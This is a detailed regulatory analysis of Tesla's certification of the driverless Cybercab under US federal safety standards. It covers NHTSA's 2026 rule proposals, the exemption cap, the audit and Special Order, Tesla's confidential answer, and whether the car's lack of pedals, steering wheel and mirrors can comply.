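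In July the American standards were still at the "pre-rule" stage, with no proposed text. Morrison expects NHTSA to finish them under the current administration, but Sidley doubts it. That doubt seems justified, because NHTSA has not finished even the much simpler change to the tire placard.

### What a proposal implies about the present rule

NHTSA's proposals leave open whether the current standards require a brake pedal in cars without driver controls. Proposing that these cars need no pedal suggests that they need one now, but agencies also amend rules to make explicit what they think the rules already mean.

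NHTSA's descriptions mostly support the first reading. The agency wrote in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that the change would "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals". It also wrote that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once the updates were complete, which implies that some vehicles need them now. Sidley likewise advised manufacturers that the existing brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect.

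NHTSA (2019) had already taken this position in an early notice about adapting the standards. The notice used No. 135 as its example of a standard with a "manual control required" and No. 126 as its example of a different problem, a test that nobody can carry out without manual controls.

Some evidence supports the second reading. In its official summary of the brake proposal, NHTSA wrote that the changes would "clarify" definitions, requirements and test procedures. National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025) described the first three rulemakings as clarifying "the applicability, or lack thereof" of the standards. A proposal is also not law, and NHTSA can still change or withdraw it, as it did with AV STEP. A court interpreting the 1995 brake rule would start from its text, not from a description NHTSA wrote 31 years later.

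An amendment can simply confirm an existing interpretation, as with the tire placard. The 2026 proposal would write into the standard essentially the answer NHTSA gave Google in 2016, so it does not imply that a placard on the left is unlawful today.

By contrast, NHTSA told Google that the foot-brake wording would need a formal change, which the agency has now proposed. Its refusal on the turn-signal control in No. 108 was also based on the wording. The first reading is much more convincing for these two standards, and the word "clarify" in a summary does little to weaken it.

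The brake proposal may still help a manufacturer in practice. NHTSA has said that the change would come "without detriment to vehicle safety", so it would struggle to argue in court that a missing pedal is itself an urgent danger. But a manufacturer cannot defeat a finding of noncompliance by showing that the violation is harmless, and until a final rule takes effect, it would still have to show that its car complies.

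## Tesla certifies the Cybercab without an exemption, October 2024 to August 2026

Tesla showed the Cybercab to the public in October 2024 and was building it by April 2026. The company did not ask NHTSA for an exemption between those dates, and for most of that period it did not say publicly whether it thought it needed one. The earliest explicit denial appears to date from spring 2026, when Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, answered "No" to a question on X.

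### From the unveiling to the first denial

Twenty Cybercabs carried guests alongside 30 Model Y cars at the unveiling on 10 October 2024. On an earnings call later that month, CEO Elon Musk stressed that the Cybercabs had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody could have intervened manually, according to AllMind AI's *TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). The Reuters journalist Abhirup Roy recalls that Musk also promised to sell the car for less than $30,000. Within days of the event, NHTSA said that Tesla had not requested an exemption, as Claims Journal's *Musk’s Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024) reported.

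A year later, Tesla's leaders were giving different accounts of whether the car would have manual controls. The Autopian quoted Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, who told Bloomberg in October 2025 that "it can have a steering wheel and pedals" if the rules required it. Musk ruled out manual controls on 6 November, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way*, and NHTSA confirmed that month that it still had no application from Tesla. By then Musk was promising production in April, according to MEXC's *Elon Musk Can’t Legally Sell The Tesla Cybercab As Promised*.

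Moravy testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026. He told the senators that many federal standards were decades old and did not adequately address automated driving, and he urged Congress to "address outdated regulations." His written evidence, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not mention the Cybercab or exemptions.

His spoken answers were a little more specific. According to a transcript of the hearing, *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), he said that Tesla designs its vehicles to exceed "all relevant safety standards". He also asked for uniform FMVSS for purpose-built automated vehicles "so that we have certainty". This request suggests that Tesla saw some legal risk in the existing standards about two months before it began regular production, though it may still have believed that it met them.

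The first Cybercab without a steering wheel left the line at Tesla's Texas factory that same month, and continuous production began in April, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026). Around the same time, someone asked Moravy on X whether the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year would apply to the Cybercab, and he answered "No."

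News of that answer spread together with news of Tesla's earnings call on 22 April, but the limit did not come up on the call. Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026) shows Musk announcing that production had "just started" and warning that it would be "very slow" at first. Moravy spoke about battery packs and cameras. No investor or analyst asked how a car without a brake pedal could meet the federal standards.

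Moravy didn't give a reason in his answer on X. The limit applies only to vehicles that need a Part 555 exemption, so "No" implies that the Cybercab doesn't need one. Tesla could hold that view because it thinks the car meets every standard, that some standards don't apply to the car, or some combination of the two. In September, Roy still said that Moravy had offered no details with his denial.

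### What the compliance label asserts

Tesla had already made the same claim more formally, on a certification label on a Cybercab. Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, published a picture of the label on 13 March 2026. Basenor's *Cybercab Spotted With Federal Compliance Sticker* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, reports that Tesla declares on the label that the car conforms to "all applicable" federal standards on safety, bumpers and theft prevention.

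This is close to the statement that Part 567 prescribes for every passenger car. The safety standards (FMVSS) pose special problems for a driverless car, but the separate bumper and theft prevention standards do not. On the label, the manufacturer certifies that the car conforms to all applicable safety standards, without listing them. Two manufacturers could therefore put identical labels on identical cars even if one believed that the mirror rule did not apply and the other believed that cameras satisfied it.

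The Cybercab's label shows that Tesla did not certify the car under an exemption. An exempted vehicle's label must name the standards the vehicle does not meet and give an exemption number, as Nuro's did.

The labels show only that Tesla says the car meets the federal standards, though Electrek wrote that they confirmed it does. Basenor raised the possibility that the car was a pre-production unit with provisional paperwork. The labeled car may instead have had manual controls. Tesla was building Cybercabs both with and without a steering wheel, and a label on a car with a wheel, pedals and mirrors would not have been surprising.

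By September that doubt no longer mattered much, because Tesla had told NHTSA directly that it had certified its Austin service's Cybercabs, which lack permanently attached controls.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified the Cybercab on 26 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026). Unlike the safety label, this certificate comes from a government agency, but it covers emissions and energy use and does not address brake pedals or mirrors. The filing lists the car's maximum loaded weight as 3,730 pounds, which is too heavy for the low-speed class. That class has a 3,000-pound limit, and Nuro's delivery vehicle avoided most of the safety standards by belonging to it.

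### Whether "updated" standards explain the certification

Tesla gave no reasons, and commentators offered conflicting ones. Electrek wrote that Tesla had designed the Cybercab to comply with all "existing" standards. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) said the car complied with "updated" standards "that account for purpose-built autonomous designs". Neither article attributes its explanation to Tesla.

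By spring 2026 NHTSA had finished only one revision of its standards for driverless cars, the 2022 crash-protection rule, which did not change the brake and mirror requirements. If NHTSA had already rewritten the standards for such cars, Tesla's certification would be routine.

The later changes were all still proposals:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Revised crash-protection standards take effect |
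| 13 March 2026 | Compliance label seen on a Cybercab |
| 16 March 2026 | NHTSA proposes changes on gear displays, defrosting and wipers |
| April 2026 | Continuous production of the Cybercab begins |
| 26 June 2026 | NHTSA proposes to drop the foot-control rule for cars without driver controls |
| Early September 2026 | Cybercabs enter service in Austin; NHTSA says existing standards "remain in force" |

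The label in Merritt's picture therefore predates the first of the 2026 proposals by three days. A car certified in March had to meet the brake and mirror rules as they stood then. Gear Live (2026) says Tesla anticipated how the rules would change and put cars on the road before they did. That is a plausible guess about the company's strategy, but Tesla could not validly certify a car under a rule that NHTSA had only proposed.

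Basenor also guessed that NHTSA had quietly issued new interpretations of the standards, perhaps as part of the streamlining it announced in June 2025. That announcement, however, was about processing exemptions faster and changed no standard. Another of its guesses was that NHTSA had decided that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. That is unlikely, because the agency opened an investigation in September to find out whether Tesla had made that decision itself.

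Electrek's word "existing" is therefore better. Tesla's certificate can refer only to the standards as they stood at the time, except any the company considered inapplicable. Whether the car can meet those standards is a separate question.

### Moravy's account of Tesla's dealings with NHTSA

The fullest public statement by a Tesla executive before the launch came on the next earnings call, on 22 July 2026. An analyst from the research firm LightShed said that Jonathan Morrison, the NHTSA Administrator, was trying to get rid of the brake pedal requirement, which had seemed like a "gating factor", something that would hold Tesla back until it was resolved. The analyst asked whether Tesla needed anything else at the federal level to increase Cybercab production.

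"The short answer is no," Moravy replied, according to the transcript published by AllMind AI (2026). He said Tesla had "a great relationship" with NHTSA, especially with Morrison, and had been "open and honest" with the agency about its plans for the last couple of years. "I feel like we have a partner there", he said, though he did not want to claim that the two were in lockstep.

The analyst had asked what Tesla needed besides the change to the pedal rule, so Moravy's "no" could mean that Tesla needed nothing at all or that it needed nothing more than the changes already under way. His earlier denials make the first meaning more likely, and a week later he repeated that no cap applied to the Cybercab, according to Basenor's *Cybercab Deployment, Explained in 5 Key Points* (2026). But he did not tell the analyst that the pedal rule was irrelevant to the car, which would have been the simplest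 answer if Tesla thought so.

Earlier in the call, Moravy thanked NHTSA for its support and said that the government had "made a lot of headway" on the FMVSS. He was praising rules that NHTSA was still writing. He did not say that anyone at the agency had reviewed or agreed with Tesla's reasoning.

Tesla's openness about its plan would not amount to approval, and NHTSA's silence after the labels appeared in March had no legal effect. But that openness makes it less likely that the certification surprised the agency. If Moravy's account is right, NHTSA had known for about two years that Tesla intended to build a car without driver controls, and had known since at least November 2025 that no application had arrived. According to Basenor, the agency had publicly said that it looked forward to working with Tesla if the company sought an exemption.

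NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on 31 July. A few days later, Axios judged that this made Tesla even less likely to apply for one, reasoning that the agency's stated limits on judging driving software would encourage Tesla to certify the car itself.

### The cap and Tesla's production plans

An exemption had little appeal because Tesla planned to build the Cybercab in large numbers. In October 2024 the company was aiming for more than 2 million a year, with volume production starting in 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Tesla TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). In its April 2026 earnings presentation, Tesla predicted that the Cybercab "will be the largest volume vehicle in the fleet over time", as quoted in Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026). Musk said on that quarter's call that a two-seat car should make up most of Tesla's output because 90 percent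 of miles driven involve only one or two people.

By July the Texas factory had the capacity to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to EVwire's (2026) summary of Tesla's shareholder update.

| Figure | Vehicles | Relative to the yearly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on exempted vehicles | 2,500 a year | 1 |
| Cybercabs that NHTSA counted in September 2026 | About 1,000 in total | 0.4 |
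| Cap proposed in the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act | 90,000 a year | 36 |
| Factory capacity in July 2026 | Over 125,000 a year | 50 |
| Target from October 2024 | Over 2 million a year | 800 |

At full capacity, the factory could use up a year's allowance in about a week. Even the higher cap Congress was considering would leave more than a quarter of its capacity idle.

Moravy told the Senate committee that Tesla had invested over $2 billion in its Texas production line for automated vehicles. Spread over the 5,000 cars that an exemption allows in two years, that comes to $400,000 per car, and Musk wanted to sell the car for less than $30,000. Spread over two years of production at 125,000 cars a year, it comes to $8,000 per car.

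Yet by September 2026 Tesla had not built enough cars for the cap to limit it. The roughly 1,000 cars that NHTSA counted would have used only 40 percent of one year's allowance. If Tesla built nearly all of them after late April, it averaged about 7 a day, which over a full year would come to just above the cap of 2,500. Tesla could therefore have run its first months of service under an exemption while it waited for the new brake and mirror rules.

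Timing was one obstacle to this. Zoox waited a little over 11 months for its commercial exemption, so if Tesla had applied soon after the unveiling, it might have had an answer before production began. But in 2024 the example Tesla had to go by was GM, which had just given up after more than two years without a decision. The conditions attached to an exemption were another obstacle. Zoox may not sell its vehicles to the public, and a similar condition would have ruled out the private sales that Musk had promised.

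A bigger difficulty is that applying for an exemption means admitting that the car does not comply. If Tesla had told NHTSA that the Cybercab fails the foot-control rule and received an exemption for the first 2,500 cars, it could not easily have certified later cars of the same design as fully compliant. It would have had to stop production at the cap until the rules changed. By certifying the car from the start, Tesla kept the option of unlimited production but risked a recall.

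Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, told Roy that Musk could adopt a "creative interpretation" of the rules and "flood the market" with Cybercabs, and that regulators might then need years to resolve the matter. Tesla's slow start suggests that such large numbers are some way off. Musk told investors in July that Tesla had to gather driving data with Cybercabs retrofitted with steering wheels and pedals before it could put many on the road. So in 2026 the software's lack of readiness limited the fleet more than any federal cap would have.

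Those retrofitted cars also show that Denholm's fallback was technically possible. According to Tesla North, Tesla planned a version with a steering wheel and pedals for the second quarter of 2026, which Musk called necessary for a smooth increase in production. If it also had mirrors, such a car would avoid the main conflicts with the standards, but it would defeat much of the design's purpose.

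### What Texas required before the service could start

Tesla also had to comply with state law. At the February hearing, Senator Ted Cruz named Texas as a state where companies can run driverless vehicles commercially, in contrast to New York, which requires a driver to be present. Tesla's existing robotaxi service in Texas used the Model Y, which has all the usual controls, so its compliance with federal standards had not been in question.

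The Texas Transportation Code has set conditions for automated vehicles since 2017. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law and must have a recording device, registration, a title and insurance. Its automated driving system must comply with applicable federal law and the FMVSS. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, also requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers commercially with no human driver. The applicant must state in writing that its vehicles meet the conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails, and it must have a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles.

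Texas therefore requires the operator to vouch for federal compliance, but the requirement is weaker than it sounds because it covers only "applicable" federal law. The same word allows a manufacturer to decide privately which standards its car has to meet. The condition also refers to the driving system, for which no FMVSS yet exists, and it covers a missing pedal or mirror only on a broader reading. A company that had already certified its car under federal law could make the Texas statement on the same reasoning.

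The department relies on the applicant's statement and does not test the car against the federal standards, so a Texas authorization is not evidence that the Cybercab meets them. If NHTSA made a final decision that the car does not comply, Tesla would have to defend what it told the state as well as what it printed on the label.

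## The audit, the Special Order and Tesla's confidential answer, September to December 2026

Tesla opened the Cybercab service on Thursday, 3 September 2026, with an invitation-only event and dozens of cars on the streets of Austin, according to Condon's *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (2026). NHTSA at first said publicly that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026). But on 4 September it announced an Audit Query, AQ26002, which it had formally opened on launch day.

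NHTSA moved much faster than it had with Zoox, when it opened an audit eight months after the company's certification. If Moravy's account of Tesla's openness was right, the agency had plenty of time to prepare.

### What NHTSA announced

In its one-page opening notice, NHTSA said it would examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification and consider how far the certification depended on decisions that certain standards are "inapplicable to the Cybercab". NHTSA had therefore identified the inapplicability argument as a possible part of Tesla's case before it questioned the company under oath.

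NHTSA was a little sharper in its press statement, where it called the audit an "enforcement action" and said that it investigates when certified vehicles "appear to not adhere" to the standards. It mentioned its eight rulemakings, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but said that the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes them. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the agency supports automated vehicles but must ensure that "all of our laws are followed".

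Neither document contains a finding against Tesla, but Condon notes that NHTSA investigates only certifications it believes might violate the rules.

Tesla did not respond to Condon's request for comment. Its shares fell nearly 6 percent on 4 September, erasing the previous day's gains. The rides continued, and no state or city official had to decide whether the design was lawful. Texas authorizes companies without approving each vehicle model, and Austin mostly coordinates and prepares for emergencies, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026).

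An application for an exemption would have changed the case, but WardsAuto reported on 9 September that Tesla had still not made one.

### The Special Order and its penalties

NHTSA issued its Special Order on 10 September, a week after the launch, and the press reported it on 15 September. According to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), Peter Simshauser, the agency's Chief Counsel, signed the order and addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and its associate general counsel for regulatory affairs. The order contains 21 requests, and Tesla had 20 days to answer them.

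Tesla had received such an order before. In 2023 NHTSA demanded sworn answers about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, because owners might have been able to change its settings and drive for long periods without being prompted to apply force to the steering wheel. That order, too, required a declaration from a responsible officer (NHTSA, 2023).

The order requires Tesla to explain its certification of the Cybercab and hand over the evidence for it, so Lambert's headline, that Tesla must "prove" the car is legal to sell, slightly overstates it. An unconvincing explanation would not cancel the certificate. NHTSA would still have to decide for itself that the car fails a standard.

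Even so, a responsible Tesla officer must swear to having directed an inquiry "reasonably calculated" to produce complete and correct answers, and must swear that Tesla searched diligently for relevant documents and gave them to NHTSA. This would make it hard for the officer to claim later that nobody had looked.

An incomplete or untruthful answer could lead to a Department of Justice lawsuit and civil penalties, which NHTSA listed in the order as $27,874 a day, up to $139,356,994.

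The Special Order's penalties are for failing to answer, and they grow with each day. Penalties for building a noncompliant car have the same maximum amounts but grow with each vehicle. Tesla could answer every question truthfully, owe nothing under the order and still face penalties for the cars.

Tesla is also very unlikely to face the maximum penalty of $139 million cited in news reports. At one violation a day, a 30-day delay would cost at most $836,220, and Tesla would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. For a company of Tesla's size, the lawsuit and the possible criminal charges for falsifying or withholding information are more serious threats.

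### The fleet and the expansion plans

In request 1, NHTSA asks for the total number of Cybercabs, a photograph of the certification label, the car's SAE automation level, and every place where Tesla runs the cars or expects to run them. SAE International, an engineering body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5, and a car at level 4 or 5 needs no human to take over.

The count would replace a rough estimate. In October, NHTSA opened a separate review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Its notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), again gave a figure of 1,000 vehicles, but that figure included Model Y cars. The photograph would end the uncertainty about the label seen in March.

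Tesla must also describe the Cybercab's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. These can include a maximum speed, types of road, hours of the day and weather. A level 4 car can drive itself only within these limits. If a Cybercab gets stuck outside them, somebody has to move it another way, perhaps with controls that staff attach, so this answer is relevant to NHTSA's later questions about temporary equipment.

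Request 2 covers Tesla's plans to add vehicles and locations. Tesla had already told NHTSA that it would expand gradually. A detailed plan would show how soon the fleet might pass 2,500 cars (the yearly limit for an exemption) and how many cars Tesla might have to recall if NHTSA rejected the certification. It would also help the agency decide how urgently to act.

### How Tesla reached its certificate

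Three requests concern the certification as a whole. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every standard that it considers applicable and certified the car to meet (request 3), and to explain how it decided which standards apply (request 4) and how it determined that the car meets each one (request 8).

Part 571 states which standards cover passenger cars, so NHTSA can tell from Tesla's list alone which ones are missing. A short list would suggest that Tesla is relying on the inapplicability argument. If the list includes the standards on brakes and rear visibility, Tesla must have another explanation for the missing pedal and mirrors.

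Request 4 also covers "parts" of standards. Without that word, Tesla could truthfully list the brake standard as applicable and not mention that it had excluded the one paragraph requiring a foot control.

Request 8 also requires Tesla to state what kind of test or analysis it relied on for each standard, and which compliance option it used where a standard offers more than one.

The answers on testing could be the most informative part of the file for engineers. The official brake test is written for cars with a pedal, so Tesla might have sent an electronic command instead, fitted a temporary pedal or calculated the result. Each choice implies a different view of what the standard requires. Dated test reports would also show whether Tesla did this work before it put certification labels on the cars. The law forbids certifying a car without reasonable care.

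Under Request 9, Tesla must also hand over anything indicating that the Cybercab does not comply with an applicable standard. This includes tests and analyses that Tesla considered failed, invalid or not really tests at all, so the company can't withhold a bad result by reclassifying it.

An internal warning could matter more here than a failed test. If a Tesla engineer or an outside laboratory had written that the car could not meet the mirror rule, NHTSA could use that to argue that Tesla had "reason to know" its certificate was false. Nothing public suggests such a document exists.

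### Temporary controls and their removal

NHTSA also considered whether Tesla had certified the Cybercab with driver controls fitted and then removed them. The opening notice describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which does not rule out temporary ones. Tesla had already retrofitted Cybercab test cars with steering wheels and pedals.

NHTSA's questions on this point follow a sequence:

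1. Can a person drive the cars using temporarily attached controls (request 5)?
2. Did Tesla rely on such controls, or on other equipment for a human driver, to certify compliance with any standard, and if so, which ones (request 6)?
3. How does removing the equipment fit with the make-inoperative prohibition (request 7)?

49 U.S.C. 30122(b) prohibits manufacturers, among others, from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard. If Tesla relied on a temporary brake pedal to certify the car, it has to explain why it may remove the pedal before passengers get in. If Tesla did not rely on temporary equipment, the prohibition matters much less, but it has to explain how a car that never had a pedal satisfies a rule requiring one.

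NHTSA's questions on individual standards repeatedly use the phrase "other equipment for use by a human driver", which is broad enough to cover mirrors that staff clip on and take off. For each standard, Tesla must state whether its answer changes when temporary equipment is in the car, so it cannot describe a Cybercab with a steering wheel and let the agency assume that the cars in passenger service are equipped the same way.

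The questions in the order show that NHTSA thought Tesla might have used temporary controls in this way. The order does not establish that Tesla did, as Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* points out.

NHTSA also asks whether any control on the touchscreen lets an occupant move the car, according to 凤凰网's *无方向盘无踏板，美监管机构要求特斯拉限期解释Cybercab认证问题* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A "yes" might help Tesla claim that the car has a form of manual control. But it might also turn a passenger seat into a driver's seat under the 2022 crash-protection rules, which would bring special requirements. NHTSA has not publicly ruled on whether a button on a screen would count as a manual control.

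### Standards that Tesla says do not apply

In Request 10, NHTSA requires Tesla to list every standard, or "aspect" of one, that Part 571 applies to passenger cars but that Tesla contends does not apply to the Cybercab. NHTSA's example of the reasoning it expects is that a standard was developed for human-driven vehicles, without considering a car that performs the whole driving task itself. Lambert regards this inapplicability argument as the core of Tesla's likely defense.

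NHTSA's wording is awkward for Tesla because, to answer, the company has to accept for the sake of argument that the text of Part 571 covers the Cybercab, and then explain why the text should not be followed. A company confident of its position might dispute that the text covers the car, for example by arguing that a provision about the "driver" does not, by its own terms, apply to a car without one.

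Tesla must also explain whether its certificate depends on each claim that a rule does not apply. Tesla could legitimately argue both that the mirror rule does not apply and that, if it does, the cameras satisfy it. But NHTSA could not tell from that argument which position Tesla held when it certified the car. The question requires Tesla to identify the basis it relied on, and if Tesla later gave a different one, it would contradict its sworn answer.

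This answer would explain Tesla's position to outsiders better than any of the others. It would also interest other manufacturers, because any company that builds driverless cars could use the argument that a standard does not apply to them.

### Questions on individual provisions

From request 11 onward, NHTSA goes through specific provisions, mostly by paragraph number.

| Request | Provision | What Tesla must explain | What the answer would reveal |
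|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | No. 101, controls and displays | Whether and how the car has the required controls, warning lights and gauges | Whether Tesla thinks the car has a driver, and who or what that is |
| 12 | No. 102, transmission | Whether and how the car displays the gear position | Whether there is a display and who can see it |
| 13 | No. 108, turn signals | Whether the signal cancels by steering wheel rotation and has a manual control | How Tesla deals with a rule that names two missing parts |
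| 14 | No. 111, rear visibility | Whether Tesla decided that any of the requirements do not apply, and why | Its legal reasoning on mirrors and the rearview image |
| 15 and 16 | No. 111, mirrors | Whether the car has inside and outside mirrors, with drawings | Whether Tesla relies on mirrors that are fitted only at times |
| 17 | No. 111, rearview image | Whether the car has a compliant image | Whether anyone in the car sees the camera's picture |
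| 19 | No. 135, brakes | How the car meets the foot-control rule | Whether Tesla relies on a pedal, a substitute or inapplicability |

The questions on rear visibility separate the law from the facts. Under request 14, Tesla can argue that the mirror rule does not apply, but under requests 15 and 16 it must still state whether the car has mirrors. A general answer that the Cybercab "complies" with No. 111 would satisfy neither part. Separating them would make it harder to avoid the question the 2016 Google letter left open, whether a car may have no mirrors.

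NHTSA is less neutral about the brake pedal. In request 19 it quotes the rule that "a foot control" must activate the service brakes. According to Carscoops, the agency also reminds Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this rule if the car has no foot-operated service brake. It then asks Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab complies. It also asks how the cars comply without a formal exemption.

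NHTSA had taken the same position against Zoox, but the agency has now stated it to Tesla in a document about the Cybercab. That weakens any claim that Tesla exercised reasonable care for Cybercabs built after 10 September.

That leaves Tesla few possible answers to request 19. It can point to a foot control, temporary or otherwise, argue that the paragraph does not apply to the Cybercab, or argue that something else counts as a foot control. Rivers allows that the car may have hidden equipment or that Tesla may have found a creative reading, but knows of neither.

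### Tesla gets 30 more days

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, which would have moved the deadline from 30 September to 25 November. NHTSA gave it until 30 October. That gave the company 50 days in all, slightly less than the two months NHTSA had given Zoox in 2022.

Extensions are common in NHTSA investigations. In August 2026 the agency granted Tesla's full request for six more weeks to answer one question in another inquiry, after the company explained that it needed time to locate and compile the information (NHTSA, 2026).

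Tesla's request for more time is weak evidence about the strength of its certification, because the order required more than an explanation of Tesla's reasons. Tesla also had to search its records for contrary evidence and have an officer swear that the search was complete. Taking 11 weeks is harder to justify for the questions about which standards apply, since a manufacturer arguably ought to have those answers ready on the day it certifies a car.

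Tesla kept planning as though the certificate would stand. On its 21 October earnings call, Moravy said the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). He did not say how many or at what price. Tesla wanted to learn how to hand the cars over and how private ownership would work alongside a managed fleet. Musk said Tesla would keep most Cybercabs for its own ride service. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, said the company aimed to start Robotaxi service in Dallas in November.

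Even a few private sales would complicate the case, because a recall that added a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors would leave the buyers with a different car from the one they chose.

### An answer that the public cannot read

Tesla answered the order, but its public file consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers reported this on 6 November. The public cannot tell which standards Tesla listed, whether it used temporary controls or what it wrote about the brake pedal.

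Part 512 of NHTSA's regulations governs claims of confidentiality. A company sends its request to the Chief Counsel, marks the information it wants to protect and explains why it qualifies. It also supplies a redacted copy for the public file, which contains almost nothing if the company claims that everything is confidential.

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), from a different Audit Query, Tesla, for example, asked the Chief Counsel to protect all material it had marked "Confidential Business Information" in a page header or "CBI" in a file name. It relied on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

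The Chief Counsel decides whether information the company has labeled confidential qualifies for that treatment, and can reject the claim in whole or in part. The company may then ask for reconsideration. NHTSA must keep properly claimed material confidential until the Chief Counsel decides. If someone has requested the documents under FOIA, Part 512 sets a deadline of 20 working days, which NHTSA can extend. Otherwise, the Chief Counsel must decide within a reasonable time.

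A confidentiality claim over the whole answer looks too broad. Test data, software details and expansion plans could plausibly be commercial secrets. But the certification label is on cars that the public rides in, and any passenger can see whether there is a mirror. Tesla's view of which federal standards apply is a legal argument about public rules, and reading it seems unlikely to give a competitor an unfair advantage. FOIA also requires an agency to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

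Zoox kept less from the public in 2022, when it left its general legal argument readable.

Still, the secrecy is weak evidence of the quality of Tesla's reasoning, because the company routinely claims confidentiality. Shepardson reported that in June 2025 Tesla told NHTSA that all its answers about the safety of its robotaxi service in Texas were confidential. The agency responded that federal law restricts its release of information that companies label confidential. Two months later, in another Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version of a response existed because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it.

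NHTSA's investigators can still use Tesla's confidential answer to ask further questions, inspect cars or prepare a decision. The Safety Act also lets the agency disclose confidential information when the information is relevant to a proceeding under the Act. Tesla's reasoning would probably become clearer if NHTSA published an initial decision of noncompliance, even if the test data stayed secret.

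### The case in early December 2026

AQ26002 still appears to be open. NHTSA has announced no finding that the Cybercab violates a standard, no decision on Tesla's confidentiality claim and no further order. It has not said publicly whether it considers Tesla's answer complete. Tesla's certificate therefore remains in effect, and the company can keep carrying passengers in the cars.

The Safety Act sets no deadline for this kind of audit. At the pace of the Zoox case, Tesla would receive a report of apparent noncompliances in June 2028. NHTSA may move faster this time because it has already worked through most of the same questions and Tesla's fleet is much larger. It could also finish its new brake and mirror rules first, but those would not cover the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs already in the audit.

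## Whether the Cybercab can comply with the standards as they stand

Tesla's sworn explanation of its certification is confidential, so outsiders can assess only the arguments that seem open to the company. NHTSA's questions point to most of these, and Google and Zoox tried some of them earlier. Tesla could argue that the provisions that are hard for the Cybercab to meet do not apply to it, that the car complies when it has temporary driver controls, that it achieves the same purpose by other means, or that the rules are about to change. The company has not said publicly which of these arguments, if any, it relies on.

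The Cybercab has to satisfy every provision that covers it, so NHTSA needs to find only one that it fails. According to Understanding AI's *How Donald Trump could help Elon Musk with his robotaxi plans*, a car with no steering wheel or pedals probably cannot comply with the standards as written, although some of them only assume that such parts exist. Tesla's chances on each provision depend heavily on whether the provision requires a part or only assumes that the car has it.

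### Whether the awkward provisions apply

The inapplicability argument has four steps:

1. A manufacturer certifies only that its car meets the "applicable" standards.
2. Many provisions concern what a driver must be able to see or reach, and the federal rules define a driver as an occupant seated behind the steering control.
3. A Cybercab in passenger service has no steering control, so no occupant fits the definition.
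4. A provision about what the driver sees or reaches has nothing to regulate in such a car, so Tesla may certify the car without meeting it.

NHTSA told Google in 2016 that the standards dated from a time when it was "reasonable to assume" that every car would have a steering wheel, pedals and a human driver. In 2022 the agency added that a driver is by definition an occupant, which makes it harder to claim that a computer is the driver.

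NHTSA's best reply is the one it gave Google, that the driver is whatever does the driving. On that reading the provision still applies, and the manufacturer must show that the computer satisfies it. This is easier for some provisions than for others. A brake lamp mounted high inside the rear window must not cast reflections that the driver might see, and NHTSA thought Google might be able to certify that its design kept reflections out of the system's "eyes". But the test of the rearview image depends on where the driver's eyes are, and NHTSA concluded that Google could not certify to it because a computer has no eye position.

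Tesla has a reasonable case on provisions like these because its reading is closer to the definition than NHTSA's. But a court could accept that the Cybercab has no driver and still find that a display nobody can see does not meet a requirement that it be visible to the driver.

The argument is much weaker where a provision names a part. The brake standard requires "a foot control" and does not mention a driver, so its wording still makes sense for a car without one. To avoid the requirement, Tesla would have to argue more broadly that a whole standard does not apply to a car its drafters never imagined, a claim NHTSA anticipated in its Special Order. But the brake standard applies to passenger cars, and the Cybercab is one. NHTSA also handled the missing mirrors on Nuro's delivery vehicle through an exemption, even though it agreed that mirrors would serve no safety purpose there.

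NHTSA also told Google that the company's own "design decisions" had created the uncertainty about how to apply the standards. The same is true of Tesla, which chose not to fit a brake pedal.

| Type of provision | Example | Strength of the inapplicability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Applies only to parts the maker fits | Hand controls in No. 101 | Hardly needed, because the wording already lets the maker leave them out |
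| Describes what the driver sees or reaches | Gear display in No. 102 | Reasonable |
| Names a part and describes the driver's view | Mirrors in No. 111 | Reasonable for the view, weak for the mirror |
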